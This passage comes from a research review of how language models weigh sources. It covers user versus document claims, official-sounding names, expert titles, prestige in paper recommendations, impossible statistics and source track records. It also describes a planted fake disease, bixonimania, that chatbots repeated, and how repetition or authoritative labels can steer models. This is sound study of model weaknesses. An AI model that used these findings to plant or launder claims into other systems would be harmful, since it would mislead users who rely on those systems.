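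Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models on commonsense and maths questions. Of 54 combinations of model and dataset, 39 gave more weight to the document than to the user. On average, the user had about nine-tenths of the document's influence.

Several differences in design could explain this:

- *What the user contributes.* In the 2025 study, the user supplies a full passage of evidence. In the 2026 study, the user often offers only a sentence such as "The answer is bank, I assume", against "The answer is bank, documents say".
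- *How confident the user sounds.* "I assume" is weaker than "documents say". This can't be the whole explanation, because on the maths questions the user mostly had firmer verbs, such as "calculate" and "determine", and the lean towards documents was just as strong.
- *What the prompt asks for.* In the 2025 study, the user's message asks the model to read the user's paragraphs and then answer the question. The database text comes with no such request. Changing the order of the two passages did not remove the preference for the user, but in one model, Vicuna, it shrank from 23 points to less than two.
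- *How developers trained the models.* In the 2026 study, Llama models leaned towards the user straight after pretraining and towards documents after the later training that turns them into assistants.

The age of the models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Llama 3 8B. The model clearly favoured the user in Li, Guo and colleagues' experiment. In the other study, the assistant version slightly favoured the user on commonsense questions but favoured documents on maths.

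In a second set of prompts, Li, Chu and colleagues replaced the bare sentences with natural statements about the subject of the question. The user's influence then rose to 97% of the document's on commonsense questions and 99% on maths. Labelling a claim as coming from the user or a document had almost no effect once the claim was written in fuller prose, so models probably don't trust either source more as a general rule.

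### An advocacy group with an official-sounding name

None of these experiments tested a think tank, a campaign group or a trade association. We can therefore only infer whether the Tillbrook Institute for Wage Research would gain credibility from its name, and some parts of that inference are better supported than others.

The safest conclusion is that a source's name can make models trust it even when it has no reputation. The "Hearthview District Daily Sun" has no reporters and no archive, yet the models gave it more credit than a private individual because it sounded like a newspaper. A new or obscure advocacy group is in much the same position, since a model has learned little about it and must rely on the name. For a well-known group, a model may have been trained on thousands of pages describing it as conservative or progressive. That information could outweigh the effect of the word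 "Institute" in the group's name, leading the model to trust it more or less.

The government result is harder to apply to partisan claims. Schuster and colleagues matched each agency to its subject, so a civil registry gave people's birth dates. Registries keep such records, so it makes sense to trust one over a stranger on social media. But an agency can only forecast how many jobs a $20 minimum wage will eliminate. A model might still treat an official-sounding name as authoritative on that question, or it might distinguish between a record and a forecast, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

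The size of the effect is also uncertain. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the two tables differed only in one value and the source, so the model had little besides the source's name to help it choose between them. Real pages also differ in relevance, argument and detail. If labels have less effect in fuller prose, as Li, Chu and colleagues found, Tillbrook's name may matter less on its actual page than it would above a table. But search tools often pass on short excerpts, which give the model less to weigh against the name.

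Political questions also differ from the fictional facts, which had no moral or partisan side, and from the exam questions, which had correct answers. Developers train chatbots to present several views on contested questions, which could weaken the effect of a source's name or change how that effect appears. For example, a model might give more space to Tillbrook's estimate while still attributing it. A 12-point shift in the probability of an answer does not show that a model would state the claim as fact.

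Repetition may help an advocacy group more than its name does. If a search returns Tillbrook's page along with four sites that have copied its 90,000 figure, the model reads the claim five times, perhaps against one report from the state's labour department. In the experiments, two copies were enough to overcome a government source. Those copies were identical tables, though, and nobody has shown that reworded articles have the same effect. (Repetition in training data, where state media can publish the same text in huge volumes, works by a different route.)

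A model that prefers government sources can end up favouring one side of a dispute. If the governor campaigned for the $20 wage, the labour department's estimate comes from one side, and a model that ranks government first will favour that side even if Tillbrook's economists have done better work. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they note that interest groups can lobby and capture institutions, and they do not propose a correct ranking for models to learn.

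## Expert names, titles and academic prestige

Adding an expert's name can make a language model much more likely to accept the same claim. The size of the effect depends on what the model is asked to do with the claim, and probably also on whether the expert's field matches the subject. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, "Prof." had barely more influence than "Mr." in disputes over matters such as a birthday, where professors have no special expertise. Experiments with academic papers and with medical and legal exam questions have found larger effects.

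### Choosing between academic papers

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, had eight models recommend papers to a researcher. They wrote 250 questions on 25 topics in computer science. For each question, a model saw ten real papers and had to pick the one that best addressed it. Along with the title and abstract, it saw the authors and their institutions, the journal or conference, the number of citations and each author's h-index. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has published 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

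The researchers then changed the prestige signals but left every title and abstract alone. In one version, they swapped the signals of high- and low-prestige papers. For a question about product reviews, they swapped those of a paper from NAACL, a leading conference, which had 767 citations, and a paper from a low-ranked publication, which had 60. In another version, they made middling papers look more prestigious, raising the h-index of one paper's most prominent author from 4 to 77.

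| Model | Picks that changed after the swap | Picks that changed after the boost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% |

Across all models, 39.2% of picks changed after the swap and 21.7% after the boost. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the models ran at their default settings, which involve some randomness, and the same question asked twice could produce different picks.

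Each group's share of the picks is better evidence, because randomness should not push it in a particular direction. Top-tier papers made up 30% of each list and received 52.1% of the picks with their real signals, but only 32.5% after the swap. The share for low-tier papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Prestige therefore affected the models' choices.

The boost did much less. Models chose boosted papers 27.1% of the time, against 25.6% by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. (Chance is a rough yardstick here, because middling papers were unpopular to begin with.)

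Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot with three small open models to find out which signals mattered most. All ten entries in each list had the same title and abstract and differed only in their prestige signals. The journal or conference had the most influence, followed by the authors' h-indices and then citations. The authors' institutions had almost no influence. Together, the signals explained only a small part of the models' choices, and no version changed only an author's name.

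Telling the models to ignore prestige helped only partly. A strongly worded instruction cut the share of picks that changed when prestige signals were swapped from 44.2% to 31.4%. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to how much prestige influenced it. A milder instruction made little difference overall, and in the three commercial models slightly more picks changed than with no instruction about prestige. It told the models to disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citations, but didn't mention the journal or conference, which was the strongest signal in the pilot.

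Jinadu and colleagues call this sensitivity a bias because the user asked only for the most relevant paper. The label is debatable because an abstract reveals little about how well a study was done, and reviewers at a selective conference have usually read the whole paper. A model that uses the conference to decide between two equally relevant abstracts may be making a sensible guess.

### Answering after an expert has endorsed an option

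A model can choose a paper without adopting its conclusions. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested whether an expert's rank changes a model's answer. They added one line to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, medicine and law, saying that a certain person "thinks the answer is" a particular option. The line gave no reasons. They varied the person's rank, which in medicine ranged from first-year student to board-certified physician.

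A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly when no one endorsed an option. Its accuracy fell to 52.4% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong option and to 18.7% when a physician did. When the physician endorsed the right option, accuracy rose to 92.4%. On law questions, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 46% to about 31% when an undergraduate law student endorsed a wrong option, and to about 6% when a senior legal counsel did.

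Most of the 11 open models showed a similar pattern, though not at every step in rank. Comparisons between ranks are safer than comparisons with the unendorsed questions. Qwen2.5 14B did better on medical questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong option than when nobody endorsed anything, which suggests that adding a line to the question affected the answers. The researchers read each answer directly from the model's probabilities, so the models built for step-by-step reasoning had no chance to reason first.

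Relevance may explain why titles mattered so much more here than in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment also differed by always including a rival source.

Apparent outside confirmation can influence language models more than a claim of expertise. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked trivia questions and attributed a wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The "verified" note changed 45% to 88% of previously correct answers in seven of eight models, and in most models it had more effect than the user's claim. Neither affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. No one had verified the answers, and the models had no evidence of verification beyond the word "verified". Tillbrook's "Reviewed by" badge similarly implies outside confirmation.

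*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) found a different effect when it showed seven models true and false claims with real or fabricated academic citations. Neither the prestige of the cited journal nor the region suggested by an author's surname made a consistent difference. Prestige may matter more when a model compares ten papers than when it judges one claim.

The citation itself affected the models' judgments, but it did not always make a claim more believable. With a fabricated citation attached, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 15 percentage points more errors on true claims and 6.5 points fewer on false ones. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B also did worse on true claims and better on false ones. Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure under "authority pressure". But if a model rejects more claims of both kinds, suspicion of the citation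 explains this better than deference does. In the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, fabricated citations increased errors on false claims as well, which fits deference better. Legal claims were the least affected.

### The scientist and the spiritual leader

Models don't simply trust scientists more. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) adapted an experiment in which people in 24 countries rated impressive-sounding but empty statements, one of which ends, "It is in refining that we are guided." The statements were attributed to either Edward K. Leal, a particle physicist, or Saul J. Adrian, a spiritual leader. In a sample of 301 participants, the average credibility rating on a scale of one to seven was 4.34 for the scientist and 3.69 for the spiritual leader.

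Six models rated the same statements, once as themselves and once while role-playing as the real participants. They rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of these twelve conditions, and the other two were practically ties. GPT-5, answering as itself, favoured the spiritual leader by 0.92 points.

Guan then rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, keeping them just as empty. One new ending was "It is in quantizing that we are constrained." Ten conditions now favoured the scientist. Guan concludes that the models give higher ratings when the language fits the speaker's role, such as spiritual prose from a spiritual leader or technical prose from a physicist, whether or not the statement means anything. The change came mostly from a penalty for the mismatch. The spiritual leader's rating fell in every condition, by as much as 4.6 points, while the scientist's never rose by more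 than 0.9.

A model giving these ratings might instead take "credible" to mean that the speaker would plausibly say such a thing. A physicist who talks about refining and being guided sounds out of character, so a low rating could reflect doubt that the physicist said it rather than doubt about what was said. There were also only two statements of each kind, so the result may not extend to other wording.

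Another of Guan's experiments tested how much a good forecasting record makes models believe a person's claims on other subjects. In an invented village, one man had forecast the river correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. Each then endorsed explanations of local events, such as a summer fever that might come from the goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the six models gave natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credence (out of 100) when the better forecaster endorsed them. For spirit explanations, the difference was at most six points. The effect was smaller for spirits partly because the models gave those explanations almost no credence to begin with. But it was still smaller in four of the five models when the prompt described a village where everyone knew that spirits existed.

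The better forecaster's advantage on natural causes also shrank when he said that a river spirit guided his forecasts, although his record was the same. What an expert says about their method can therefore affect how much their record counts. These experiments don't show how models treat closer mismatches, such as a physician writing about the minimum wage.

### An invented disease with an invented author

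A made-up expert can get a claim into chatbots' answers even without a respected name. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers posted before peer review) about it. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, did not exist, and the name translates roughly as "lying loser". *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, an article on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, reports that the team also made up the authors' affiliations and funding.

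At least one paper stated outright that it was made up. Even so, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some chatbots brought up the disease when users described only symptoms. The preprints also fooled scientists, some of whom cited them in their own work.

This experiment tested the planted material as a whole and can't isolate the effect of the byline, because the team did not publish a matching set of papers without an author or with a different one. The chatbots may have responded to the medical language, the research format or the lack of any page that contradicted the claim. Some answers may not have depended on the papers at all. Copilot replied in April 2024, possibly before the first preprint, which is dated 26 April. The first blog post had appeared more than a month before that date.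 The experiment does show that chatbots can repeat a planted claim without a prestigious author behind it, since neither Izgubljenovic nor his university had any reputation.

### An expert byline on an advocacy page

For the Tillbrook page, the paper-choice results are most relevant when a chatbot decides which of several pages to cite or recommend. Janet Pruitt's doctorate might help if the pages are otherwise similar, but the chatbot could cite her page without adopting her estimate. Credibility ratings are a weaker guide, since both Wan and colleagues and Schuster and colleagues found that models' ratings often didn't match the claims they adopted.

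Mammen and colleagues' results bear most closely on whether Pruitt's byline leads a model to state the job losses as fact, because their models had to commit to an answer. The results suggest a relevant title could matter a great deal, at least in small models. But the endorsements in their study came without arguments or evidence, and the exam questions had correct answers, unlike a contested forecast.

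A match between a speaker's field and their language offers little protection against advocacy, because any competent campaign can choose a spokesperson from the right field. For example, an economist at an institute for wage research who writes about employment in the language of economics matches perfectly, but could still be an advocate.

A byline also isn't a fault in itself. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias triggers in news, treats an expert's name as a trigger only when the credential replaces evidence. Its invented example is a "leading nutrition expert" who calls a product "potentially devastating" without giving any data. If the same expert were reporting on a study she had led, her name would not count as a trigger. Pruitt's page has thirty-one references, so her estimate should be judged by whether they support it, which her title can't establish.

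None of these studies changed only the byline on a full page about a contested policy. Researchers could test the byline's effect directly by giving models two copies of Tillbrook's page, one with "PhD, Senior Fellow" and one without, and letting them answer freely. The researchers would then count how often each copy led a model to state the 90,000 figure without attributing it to anyone.

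## Research language and impossible statistics: models that notice a flaw and follow the source anyway

A careful reader of the Tillbrook page would check the research behind Janet Pruitt's estimate rather than rely on her title. Language models seem to respond more to how a source describes its method than to whether its numbers are possible. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a dissenting estimate with impossible statistics. The models followed it almost as closely as when the statistics were valid, even though they could identify most of the flaws when shown the claim alone.

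### One dissenter in a message thread

Pradhan and Goley, who work at Amazon, wrote workplace message threads in which four sources estimate the same quantity and someone asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. In one thread, an investment firm wants to know what share of customers a company called Aurex keeps. A senior partner gives a personal impression, colleagues pass on figures from a bank and an Aurex customer, and an analyst reports the result of a statistical model. The other two threads are about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county.

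The researchers wrote the analyst's message in six ways. In the retention thread, these were:

- *Bare claim.* The analyst gives only the estimate from "my churn model".
- *Sound method, no statistics.* The analyst adds that the model used 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, with a standard correction for making several comparisons.
- *Sound method, valid statistics.* The message also gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that expresses the uncertainty of an estimate, of three percentage points either side.
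- *Sound method, impossible statistics.* The interval shrinks to 0.03 points either side.
- *Unsuitable method, with and without statistics.* These two versions replace the description with technical terms that don't fit the task.

The narrow interval is impossible because of the sample size. If 75% of 2,400 customers stay, the margin of error from sampling alone is about:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

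A margin of 0.03 points would require millions of accounts.

The flaws in the other threads are harder to see. The disease analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two measures that are too noisy to correlate above roughly 0.75. The advertising analyst compares 14 regions and reports a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the advertising had no effect) of 0.00003. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the real split with all the others can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst doesn't name this test, so a reader has to infer it.

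The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Pradhan and Goley also varied which sources agreed with each other and ran more than a million trials in all.

### The Source Preference Index

To measure how far a model follows the analyst, Pradhan and Goley use the Source Preference Index (SPI):

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

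Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's, and c is the average of the other sources. An SPI of 0 means the model's estimate equals that average, and an SPI of 1 means it equals the analyst's estimate.

In one trial, the other three sources put Aurex's retention at about 82% on average, and the analyst put it at 49%, with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval was "suspicious" and that "something seems off". It then decided to give the analysis "significant weight" and settled on 52% to 55%. Taking the midpoint, 53.5%:

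SPI = (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = −28.5 / −33 ≈ 0.86

The model had moved 86% of the way to the analyst's figure. Averaging all four sources equally would have given an SPI of 0.25.

A high SPI can be reasonable, since the analyst is the only source in the thread who explains how they got their number, and Pradhan and Goley accept that a sound method deserves weight. But the SPI should fall when the statistics become impossible.

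### What the impossible figures added

When nobody else agreed with the analyst, describing a sound method moved the models most of the way towards the analyst's estimate. Valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics had about 74% of that additional effect. In an invented example, if the method alone gave an SPI of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.55. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should add nothing. Arguably, they should reduce trust in the whole analysis.

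Technical descriptions of unsuitable methods had little more influence on the models than the bare claim. This fits Guan's finding that models give higher ratings when speakers use language that suits their role.

To check whether the models had just drifted towards a precise-looking number, the researchers asked them which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the message had impossible statistics, and 7% to 36% of the time when it was a bare claim.

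The 74% is an average over three quite different flaws. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence. The researchers calculated each source's influence from how far the estimate moved when that source switched between a high and a low figure. If all four sources had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%.

| Model | Retention: method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics | Disease: method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
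|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the retention thread, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost no extra credit, which is what Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader should do. In the disease thread, every model gave the impossible correlation more weight than the valid one. A correlation of 0.97 looks like a better result than 0.71 to anyone who doesn't ask whether the measurements allow it. (These shares also include trials in which other sources agreed with the analyst, so they aren't directly comparable with the SPI results.)

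### The same claim, shown alone

Pradhan and Goley then showed the models the analyst's message alone, told them they were statistical reviewers and asked them to point out any problems. All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw.

By this measure, the models caught the impossible interval 95% to 100% of the time. Five of them caught the impossible correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 caught it in only 20%. The models caught the advertising p-value only 0% to 23% of the time, so in the advertising thread they mostly followed a source whose flaw they couldn't find. The disease thread is the clearest case of models failing to act on a flaw they could find.

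*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern with invented news articles. Four models, shown one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, flagged 98% of the fabricated passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. When the same models made forecasts from those passages, they gave the invented event as their reason. Because they flagged so many genuine passages, their suspicion would have been a poor filter even if they had applied it.

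Both comparisons change two things at once. The model sees the claim without competing sources, and it is also told to look for faults. A person who proofreads well when asked to may still miss errors when reading for another purpose. The difference between the two settings therefore can't be attributed entirely to the presence of other sources.

The models' written reasoning offers more direct evidence. Another model read the reasoning of every model except GPT-5.4, whose reasoning is not available, and judged whether it questioned the analyst's statistics. In trials with the impossible interval, the models questioned the statistics 12% to 29% of the time in the retention thread and at most about 6% of the time in the other two. After questioning a figure, a model usually still endorsed the analyst, though the rate ranged from 32% to 96% depending on the model and thread. OLMo, for example,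 suggested that the precision might be a sign of "p-hacking" (trying many analyses until one looks significant), but still answered with the analyst's 75%. Qwen called the interval "almost too precise" but went on to assume it was correct.

These rates are approximate. One of the researchers labelled 100 pieces of reasoning by hand for whether they questioned the source, and 81 of those labels matched the judging model's.

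### Conflicts of interest and seniority

Two smaller parts of the experiment bear more directly on advocacy. In the first, Pradhan and Goley took the messages about the bank, the customer and the analyst and added remarks meant to disclose a conflict of interest. The remarks raised the SPI by 0.018 on average, and by 0.056 when nobody agreed with the analyst. For comparison, replacing the analyst's bare claim with a sound method and valid statistics raised it by 0.445.

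This result is weak evidence that models ignore conflicts of interest, because only some of the remarks pointed to money. In one of those, an advertising agency had "pitched us on doubling the retainer based on these results". Others were closer to credentials, such as one in which the disease analyst "discloses" that the same model predicted the spring surge two weeks before the state's surveillance did. The published average also combines remarks about the analyst with remarks about the rival sources, which should push the estimate in opposite directions.

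The second part varied the seniority of the person who opened the thread. In the senior version, for instance, that person mentions an upcoming investment committee meeting. The average effect was zero, and no model's SPI changed by more than 0.013. Mammen and colleagues found large effects of rank, but they stated the endorser's rank. Here, the only cue to rank was the mention of a meeting, and the senior person gave an impression with no research behind it.

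Tillbrook's funding disclosure is more explicit than most of these remarks. It is still unknown whether a model would give Pruitt's estimate less weight after reading the disclosure.

### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley used linear probes to test whether Qwen and OLMo internally distinguished good claims from bad ones. They trained a probe on one thread and tested it on another. If a probe trained on customer retention also works on disease prevalence, the model probably represents the distinction generally, rather than just the details of one case. A score of 0.5 means the probe is guessing, and 1 is perfect.

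One probe, trained to separate suitable methods from unsuitable ones, scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo on threads outside its training data. Another, meant to separate possible statistics from impossible ones, scored only 0.52 and 0.56. Both models represented something like "this method seems sound" across all three subjects, but had no comparable signal for "these numbers are possible".

The method signal remained when the researchers removed the effect of each of two factors from the data, message length and the number of technical terms, so neither fully explains it. They think the signal may track whether the technical terms suit the task, which is useful but doesn't show whether the results are correct.

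When the models read the claims alone, probes for impossible numbers did separate the two kinds of claim, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the surrounding thread suppresses the signal. This may be too strong. A probe trained on the retention claims tended to label the disease claims the wrong way round, and the researchers counted this as success because it still told the two kinds apart. Also, a probe trained and tested within the retention thread identified the impossible interval almost perfectly in OLMo, with a score of 0.995. OLMo had therefore kept some trace of that interval, perhaps only its unusual digits, but both models lacked a general signal that would apply to any impossible number.

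The four models that can run with or without extended reasoning showed the same pattern in both modes. Versions of OLMo from later stages of training were better at discounting unsuitable methods, but the SPI gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

Pradhan and Goley suggest that this comes from the training text. Technical vocabulary is a fair guide to quality in published writing, and published statistics are nearly always consistent with each other, so checking them would rarely help a model learn to predict such text. They did not test this explanation.

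### Exchanging two sources' records

The impossible statistics required models to find a problem for themselves. Zhang and colleagues removed that difficulty by stating each source's past accuracy. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and tested 13 models. In one scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. One observer's earlier reports were right in seven of eight cases and the other's in four of eight. The history-swap effect is the change in the model's choice when the observers exchange records:

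Δ = P(B | LH) − P(B | HL)

B is the answer the second observer supports, here the lower cabinet. HL means the first observer has the better record, and LH means the second does. If a model picks the lower cabinet in 30% of HL scenarios and 63% of LH scenarios, the effect is 33 percentage points. A model that always sided with the observer with the better record would score 100, and one that ignored the records would score zero.

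The table gives results on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios for the eight models that almost always recognised the better record when asked directly. The last column shows how much the models' choices changed when the same information appeared in a different order.

| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of reordering the text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
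| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B could identify which observer had been right more often but never used that information, while GPT-6 Sol always used it. The order of the text affected Qwen3.5-27B far more than the observers' track records did.

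If a model had only the two records and took them at face value, Bayes' rule would favour the better observer by seven to one. GPT-6 Sol's consistency looks right by that standard. However, each scenario also includes an earlier trusted record and incomplete evidence, so there could be other reasons for a model's choice. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either answer as correct.

They also varied how many independent observations supported a report. For Qwen3.5-27B, a repeated report from the same messenger changed the choice by 2.0 points, a second messenger relaying the same observation changed it by 5.7, and a second messenger with a separate observation changed it by 58.7. This is more encouraging than Schuster and colleagues' results, in which one user's repeated table outweighed a government agency. But the scenarios state which observation each message came from, while sites that copy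 Tillbrook's 90,000 figure may not say where they got it.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a real, named news site had given a different answer and asked again. The 132 sites differed in popularity and in reliability, measured by combining existing ratings. When two sites made the same claim about the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable one only 51% to 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Popularity had slightly more influence than reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim was likely to be true, but no better at using the source's reliability.

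The models misjudged the sites, which was part of the problem. Their ratings of the sites had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ratings. The models also made limited use of their own ratings, which had a correlation of 0.46 with how far their beliefs moved. If they had relied on those ratings alone, that correlation would have been close to 1.

### Warnings in the prompt

Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions to make the model more careful. The first, a general instruction to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically, made little difference. The second told the model to check that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist that named the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for its sample. They regard the checklist as unrealistic because whoever writes it must already know what is wrong.

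The table gives the SPI without a warning and with the two stronger ones, when nobody agreed with the analyst.

| Model | Impossible: no warning | Check statistics | Checklist | Valid: no warning | Check statistics | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
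| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Instructing the models to check statistics made every model rely less on the analyst, whether the statistics were valid or not. In most models, reliance fell by similar amounts in both cases. This fits the earlier test, in which the models found something to criticise in every claim they reviewed. If a model always finds a problem when asked to look for one, asking will make it more suspicious but no better at telling valid statistics from invalid ones.

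Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt produced selective judgement, only "blanket skepticism", but their numbers are somewhat more favourable. With the checklist, the gap between trust in valid statistics and trust in impossible ones widened in all six models. It grew from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. No model met the researchers' standard that trust in impossible figures should fall without trust in valid ones falling too. Oddly, the checklist made Qwen and OLMo rely more on the analyst, whether the statistics were valid or impossible.

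Warnings about the source itself, rather than its statistics, can also fail. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents about invented subjects, written in the style of sources ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction. One was a fan-fiction story that mentions the budget of a nonexistent government institute. The instructions told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if they had no better source. All the models could identify the better sources, but each still repeated the unreliable source's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. They did much better when a reliable document was also available. Models that reason at length failed less often. All the models tested are now well over a year old.

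Zhang and colleagues had more success with three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts just before the question, including each observer's record, raised the history-swap effect in Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source made little further difference. Adding a rule that told the model to consider past reliability, evidence quality and independence raised the effect to 64.4 points. Qwen3.6-27B ended at 65.0, but the records barely affected the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

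Zhang's rule tells a model to use a fact it has already been given, while Pradhan and Goley's warning requires it to discover that a number is wrong. A chatbot reading the web usually has to discover errors itself, since pages don't come with a verified record of their publisher's accuracy. Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site themselves before answering. This raised the correlation between a site's reliability and its influence from about 0.03 to 0.09, which is still very low.

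### From estimates to policy claims

None of these experiments included a policy dispute, and most required a single number or choice as the answer. In an open-ended answer, even a model with an SPI of 0.86 might attribute the figure to the analyst and describe it as doubtful.

In Pradhan and Goley's threads, only one source ever described its method. A methods paragraph on the Tillbrook page might therefore have a large effect if the other pages gave only figures. If the state's labour department also explained its method, we couldn't predict from these results which estimate a model would follow.

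Impossible statistics are also unusually easy to detect, because arithmetic can expose them. An advocacy group can instead publish a valid interval around an estimate that depends on favourable assumptions, for example that restaurants won't raise their prices when wages go up. A checklist of statistical errors wouldn't catch this, because the numbers would contain no such errors. A reader would have to know which assumptions economists dispute.

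## Whether models learn from training text which sources to trust

A language model can learn during training to absorb claims from one kind of source more than from another. Researchers have shown this in small experiments with artificial tags, where one tag came before statements that were consistent with the rest of the training text and another came before statements that weren't. A "reviewed by" badge might work the same way if it stayed in the training text and usually appeared beside accurate claims, but both conditions are doubtful for real web pages.

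### What remains of a web page

AI companies rarely publish how they prepare training text, so the best information comes from two public datasets. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection from the company Hugging Face. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) documents DCLM, a project for comparing ways of selecting training text. Both start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

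FineWeb first checks each page's address against a blocklist of adult sites. The Tillbrook page passes, as would any other advocacy page. *FineWeb2* (2025), which reuses FineWeb's first steps for other languages, also puts this check first.

Next, a program called Trafilatura extracts the main text from the page's code. Penedo and colleagues chose it because Common Crawl's own text versions contained too much boilerplate, such as menus. This step removes the logo because it is an image and the schema.org labels because they are code. It also removes the badge if the badge is an image. If the badge is text, the extractor's rules determine whether it is kept. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) explains that jusText, an older tool that Trafilatura can fall back on, classifies each block of text by its length, its links and how many very common words it contains. "Reviewed by the Tillbrook Academic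 Council" is short and has few common words, so it looks more like a menu item than a paragraph.

The funding disclosure is more likely to survive in DCLM, which uses an extractor called Resiliparse. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of extractors, found that Resiliparse kept 22.8% of the sample boilerplate and Trafilatura kept 6.6%. Li, Fang and colleagues found that models trained on text from either extractor had similar ability. They chose Resiliparse because it runs eight times as fast, and that choice may determine whether the disclosure reaches a model.

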